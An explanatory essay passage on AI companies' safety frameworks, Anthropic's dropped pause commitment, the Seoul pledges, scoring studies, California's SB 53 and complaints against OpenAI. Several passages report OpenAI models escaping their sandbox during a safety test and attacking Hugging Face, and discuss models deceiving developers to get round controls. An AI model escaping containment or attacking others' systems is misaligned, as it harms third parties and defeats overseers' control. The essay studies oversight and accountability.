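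The promise was therefore weakest where people most wanted to rely on it. In the story behind the critics' metaphor, Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he asked for release, but Anthropic's board could weaken the policy itself. The trustees could have prevented this if the policy had required their consent. It would also have helped to delay any looser rule until six months after publication. Anthropic could still have corrected its mistakes, but it could not have relaxed a threshold for a model due to launch the next month. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that would be easier to keep, such as spending a minimum amount on the safety goals and getting the board's approval before deploying a model above a certain level of ability.

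### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic still stopped some work after dropping its pause commitment. In the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was also pausing work after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic halted cyber evaluations, paused some of its model-training environments and reassigned about 150 engineers.

By then the policy contained only a statement, added in April, that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no rule required it. The summer's decisions support Karnofsky's view that a company can stop without having promised to. These measures required sacrifices, since halting an evaluation delays knowledge about a model and moving engineers to one problem takes them off another. But they came while AI developers' security was under intense public scrutiny, so it is hard to tell how much was due to caution and how much to pressure.

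The pauses were also much narrower than the one in the old policy, which could have stopped work on a whole model. A company can pause training in one risky environment and continue in the others, which may be sensible if the fault is in that environment. Such a pause is little evidence of whether Anthropic would stop developing its best model if it could not make the model safe.

In September Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. An embedded evaluator can see much more than someone who reviews a finished Risk Report, because many important decisions never reach a report. An outside evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June might have heard about the alert and asked why the test was still running. The US Navy gets a similar benefit from the government supervisors it assigns to its submarine contractors.

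Such a pledge can deliver much less in practice than it promises. Critics of OpenAI's version of the arrangement said that some of its assessors could not talk freely to employees or read internal messages. How well Anthropic fulfils its own pledge depends on which staff and records the evaluators can reach without asking, what they may publish, and whether the company can end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings. Even with complete access, an evaluator has no authority to order a stop unless Anthropic grants it.

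In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. He wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic tried to require this of itself under its 2023 policy, but since February 2026 it has mostly asked others to trust that it is willing to hold a model back.

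### Models that Anthropic keeps to itself

By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the companies (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some employees wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

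The sources are anonymous and the article often treats the two companies together, so it is hard to tell which claims apply to Anthropic. But Anthropic certainly has a stronger model than the ones it sells, because one of its mathematicians used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. This does not show that Anthropic is holding the model back for safety, since a company may also keep a model private because it is unfinished or too expensive to run.

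An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. This delay is the closest thing in 2026 to what the old policy would have required, because Anthropic put off making a model until it could protect it better. Outsiders would need to know which model it delayed and for how long to judge how much Anthropic gave up.

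The spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". This is right, and a reason to doubt the compromise some employees favoured. A model that never reaches the public can still damage the company's own systems, attack somebody else's during a test, as an OpenAI model did, or influence how the next model is trained. Anthropic's policy deals with this partly by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind, but the model can be in use throughout that time.

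Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public for the first time. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary checked by an editor, relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before the sale. Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute, the group he chairs, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

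Announcing just before a share sale that a model has triggered a safety rule carries some commercial risk, although investors may also take it as proof of the model's capability. Under the 2023 policy, the obvious question would have been whether Anthropic had the required safeguards or would now pause. Under the current policy, even crossing the threshold for automated research leads mainly to more security research, closer monitoring and fuller reporting. Anthropic would have to delay only if it was clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all of them had already shown that they could contain the risk.

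## Voluntary company promises and the California law that enforces them

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, eight weeks after a California law began to require large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The law did not prevent the change, because a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. But the law lets a state official seek fines from a company that breaks a safety promise. The governments that collected such promises in 2023 and 2024 could not do this.

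### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies made the most detailed of those promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

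The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the 16 signatories at the deadline of 10 February 2025 and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

Some companies published late. An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of company frameworks, shows only a draft from xAI and nothing from NVIDIA, but both had published by December 2025. By then four more companies had signed, bringing the total to 20, and 12 had a framework. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, and six, according to METR, had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

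The deadline probably did some good. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Laws that would require frameworks were also on the way, so the Seoul promise does not explain the whole increase. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the promise, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a framework.

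### What the scores measure

Publishing a framework on time shows little about whether it is good or whether the company follows it. Three studies have tried, in different ways, to measure more than timely publication.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the text of 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on factors including their documents, test results,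 past incidents and treatment of whistleblowers.

| Study | What it scores | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence that a company kept its promises | 83% (OpenAI) | 54% (average) | 13% (Apple) |
| Stelling and colleagues | How firm and complete a framework is | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% (median) | 8% (Cohere) |
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' opinion of a company's policies and conduct | C+ (Anthropic) | D- (median) | F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) |

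The first study's average is 54% in the paper and 52% in the journal's abstract. A low score may only mean that a company disclosed little. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights, but companies have good reason not to describe their defences publicly, and some signatories largely do not develop models. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

A high score can mislead too. Wang and colleagues used only companies' own disclosures, not leaks or press reports. OpenAI's 83% therefore does not reflect reports that it refused computing power to its Superalignment team, although one of the promises was to support safety staff and research. Nor does the score show whether a company would have done the same things without the promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they have done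 about it and what they changed because of it. Such reports would come much closer to testing whether the promise binds.

Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. They chose a demanding standard, so low marks were to be expected. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best of the 12 companies' provisions on each criterion. It could copy its risk committee from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, its emergency drills from NVIDIA and its named risk officer from Anthropic. It would score 54%, three times the median. The median company could therefore have promised far more by using provisions that already existed, though a provision that suits one company may be awkward for another.

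The biggest gap was in governance, which covers who decides, who can object and who checks. Most companies described how they would decide whether to release a model, but eight of the 12 scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Stelling and most of the other researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third. They disclosed this and published the reasons for every score, so others can check whether they were too generous.

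A framework can score well and still have no effect. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company earns marks for defining a threshold even if that threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. They also took every promise at face value. Anthropic's score of 34% is for an earlier version of its policy, which still contained the commitment to pause.

The Future of Life Institute's grades depend less on wording than on the opinions of the graders it chose. The institute is a campaign group, and one of its seven graders founded Encode, which co-sponsored the California law. Its most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally. This is easier to verify because it concerns published documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary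 system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Neither has agreed to go first. Neither company can break this promise until the others have agreed to it, so it does not constrain them yet.

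### Google's late report and xAI's missing thresholds

In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public without a safety report, and published a short first one about three weeks later. Google called the March release experimental and said the report would come when the model was generally available. It later said it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments. People using the model in March faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. Microsoft's "small flight" of an unreviewed model in India raised the same problem.

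Google's framework could not settle the argument because, when Stelling and colleagues assessed it, it contained no promise to publish test results, so a late report did not break it. By 2026 the framework covered manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, but the Future of Life Institute was still asking which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

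xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed a deadline that it had set for itself. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and said the final version would follow by 10 May. The Midas Project noticed that nothing had appeared, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a case of a company not doing what its framework said, because xAI had committed to sharing its test results.

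xAI published its final framework in August 2025 without the specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, which was already on the market, had scored above those thresholds on cyber tests. The draft was not yet a promise, and xAI may have had technical reasons to think the thresholds were wrong. But if it had finished the framework on time and kept them, it would have had to explain in July why Grok 4 was safe to release.

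xAI's position has improved in some ways since then. Its *Trust & Safety* page says it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models. Its current framework, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June. It requires a full risk assessment at least once a year and lets the company go ahead only if it decides that the risks are acceptable. However, it gives no figure for an acceptable risk. If keeping a system running would unjustifiably increase a danger, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" the system, which also allows xAI to leave it on.

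### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, a scale that only the largest developers reach. Most of its duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies with less revenue must publish a simpler report when they release a model.

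A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it uses, how it protects its models from theft and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

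When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

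Companies must tell the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their work involves assessing or managing these risks. A salesperson who overheard something alarming would not qualify. Large developers must give the employees who are covered a way to report anonymously.

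Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law treats as large. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protection, narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and made the summaries about internal models confidential. Earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some systems, according to the law firm Steptoe.

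State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had reason to accept a weaker version because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed his previous AI safety bill. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener said he had worked with Newsom to produce a "meaningful and impactful" bill that the governor would be willing to sign, though he did not regard the work as finished.

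The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed what the narrower definition of an incident leaves out. KQED reported that OpenAI did not have to tell the state about it, because nobody had been killed or injured and the models had escaped during a safety test. One part of the definition might still have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls in a way that shows a much greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's test was meant to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI's staff, so a lawyer could argue that the exception did not apply. The lawyer would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI rather than escaped unnoticed.

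### One condition in OpenAI's framework

The first public complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without the safeguards against misbehaviour required for a model at the High level in cybersecurity.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. The company accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model. It also said that Codex had gone through its full testing and governance process, and that its tests and experts, including the Safety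 Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy.

OpenAI has to be right both that the condition limits when the safeguards apply and that Codex lacked the autonomy. If it had a 70% chance of being right on each point, and the two were independent, its chance of being right on both would be 49%.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording of the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and the framework's table supports his reading. On the facts, OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Leading a benchmark makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model can work alone for long enough to be dangerous, but does not prove it.

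OpenAI explained the rule only in the report on the model involved in the alleged breach. If it had amended the framework before the launch and given its reasons, it would have had a strong defence under SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

A representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

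### The missing risk tiers

The second complaint depends less on interpretation than the first. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

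*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project counted at least three violations over the year, which would cost OpenAI $3 million at the maximum penalty.

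OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its work on serious risks, and said the new document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. It had published results under the older framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity.

That answer is reasonable for cyber attacks, where a reader can guess the tier from the rating, but not for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI may have assigned all the tiers internally without publishing them, and could then argue that it followed its framework. But SB 53 separately requires a public summary of the assessments and their results. OpenAI would still have to show that a summary can leave out the result on loss of control, shortly after its models had escaped from a test.

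In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A ruling on the attack would not by itself decide how to read the condition about autonomy, or whether OpenAI had to make its risk tiers public. A court's answers to those two questions would also affect other companies, because they would show how strictly a developer has to follow its own written commitments.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

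A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules seems to encourage them to write rules too vague to break. Suppose a company promises not to release a model until its filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests. If it launches when the filter blocks 93%, it breaks the law. A competitor that promises only to "consider appropriate filters" can launch with a filter that blocks 50% without breaking the law, although its model is far more dangerous.

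The two leading developers have behaved partly as this argument predicts, and both now have a separate document for regulators. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and Stelling and colleagues judged it less comprehensive than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also relied on the difference between its two documents in its answer about the missing tiers. A company can put its ambitious promises in one document and its more careful ones in the document that the attorney general will read. No one has yet tested whether California could hold a company to both.

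However, companies were weakening their promises before the law gave them a reason to. xAI removed its thresholds in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic attributed the end of its pause commitment to its competitors' behaviour, not to legal risk. A company that wants to launch quickly already has a reason to prefer loose wording, and the law adds another.

SB 53 also prompted some of the promises, because it lists subjects that a framework must cover, including internal use and security. OpenAI's new framework covers loss of control, which its older one does not. Without the new framework, the Midas Project would have had no promise on that subject to enforce. The Future of Life Institute found that several companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks still had "weak teeth". This seems to be the limit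 of a law like SB 53, which can make companies address a subject but lets them decide how much to promise about it.

Vague wording also hurts a company's reputation, because a customer, an insurer or a new employee can see that "may shut down" commits xAI to very little. But reputation is weakest as a check on the companies that most need one, because it matters most to a company that sells itself as careful, such as Anthropic, and much less to one whose customers mainly want a capable or cheap model.

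### Minimum standards, audits and faster reports

The obvious remedy is for someone outside the company to decide what a framework must promise. The European Union partly does this. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which sets criteria for their frameworks and requires them to send the frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A company that does not sign must show that it complies in another way.

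Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, which is large enough to matter against the profit from an early launch. In California the same company would face a maximum fine of $1 million for each violation.

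The Commission's powers matter more than the Code's wording. xAI's 2026 framework follows the Code closely, even in its vocabulary, but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. The Commission can ask xAI what level it applied to a particular model and why. California officials have no similar power to demand a stronger framework if they suspect one is too weak.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could answer questions that the Midas Project can only argue about from outside, such as whether OpenAI assigned the missing tiers and what its tests of Codex showed. Audits would help much less when a framework is vague, because a company that promised little will usually have kept its promises. Auditors might also check only whether the paperwork is complete, as they did with the Nimrod. To avoid this, they would have to examine some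 decisions in detail and ask whether the framework affected them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office with permanent staff to oversee developers. This could be the most useful change, since California has relied on a small non-profit group to compare system cards with frameworks. The shorter deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI announced its part within about a day of discovering it. It was unclear whether California's law required a report at all.

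These laws are weakest where a developer never sells the model. The European duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and the Act's preamble excludes models used only for internal work that is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. California requires a public report only when a developer releases a model. SB 53 requires the framework to cover internal use, but developers send their summaries about that use to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Journalists and watchdogs therefore cannot compare the summaries with the company's promises, which is the kind of comparison that led to both complaints against OpenAI.

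The gap was tolerable when companies released their best models soon after training them. Anthropic and OpenAI are now keeping much stronger models private, so most public scrutiny of those models has to wait until release, while staff may already be using them to write code and train the next models.

### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped a release without relying on any company's framework. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which added safeguards to technology that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department cited national security and used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend the model.

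Anthropic's executives had already decided that the safeguards were good enough to release the model, and the policy left the final decision to them. The department's order overruled them, and it did not depend on whether Anthropic had kept its promises. The department did not have to wait for the catastrophic harm that SB 53 is meant to prevent, and it had no revenue to lose from the suspension. In these respects it had the kind of authority to stop a decision that the Columbia investigators wanted for NASA's engineers.

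It lacked other features of the US Navy experts' authority. Those experts work from written requirements, so a shipyard knows in advance what evidence it needs to get a submarine certified. An order based on national security may come with little explanation, leaving other developers unable to tell which safeguard would have been sufficient and the public unable to tell whether the danger was real. Officials can also use such a power to favour one company or punish another, and a government that wants its own companies to win a race may choose not to use it.

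The order also concerned a model that people outside Anthropic could already use. The Future of Life Institute reported that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Those restrictions did not prevent Sol from taking part in the attack on Hugging Face that July, because OpenAI was running the model in its own tests.
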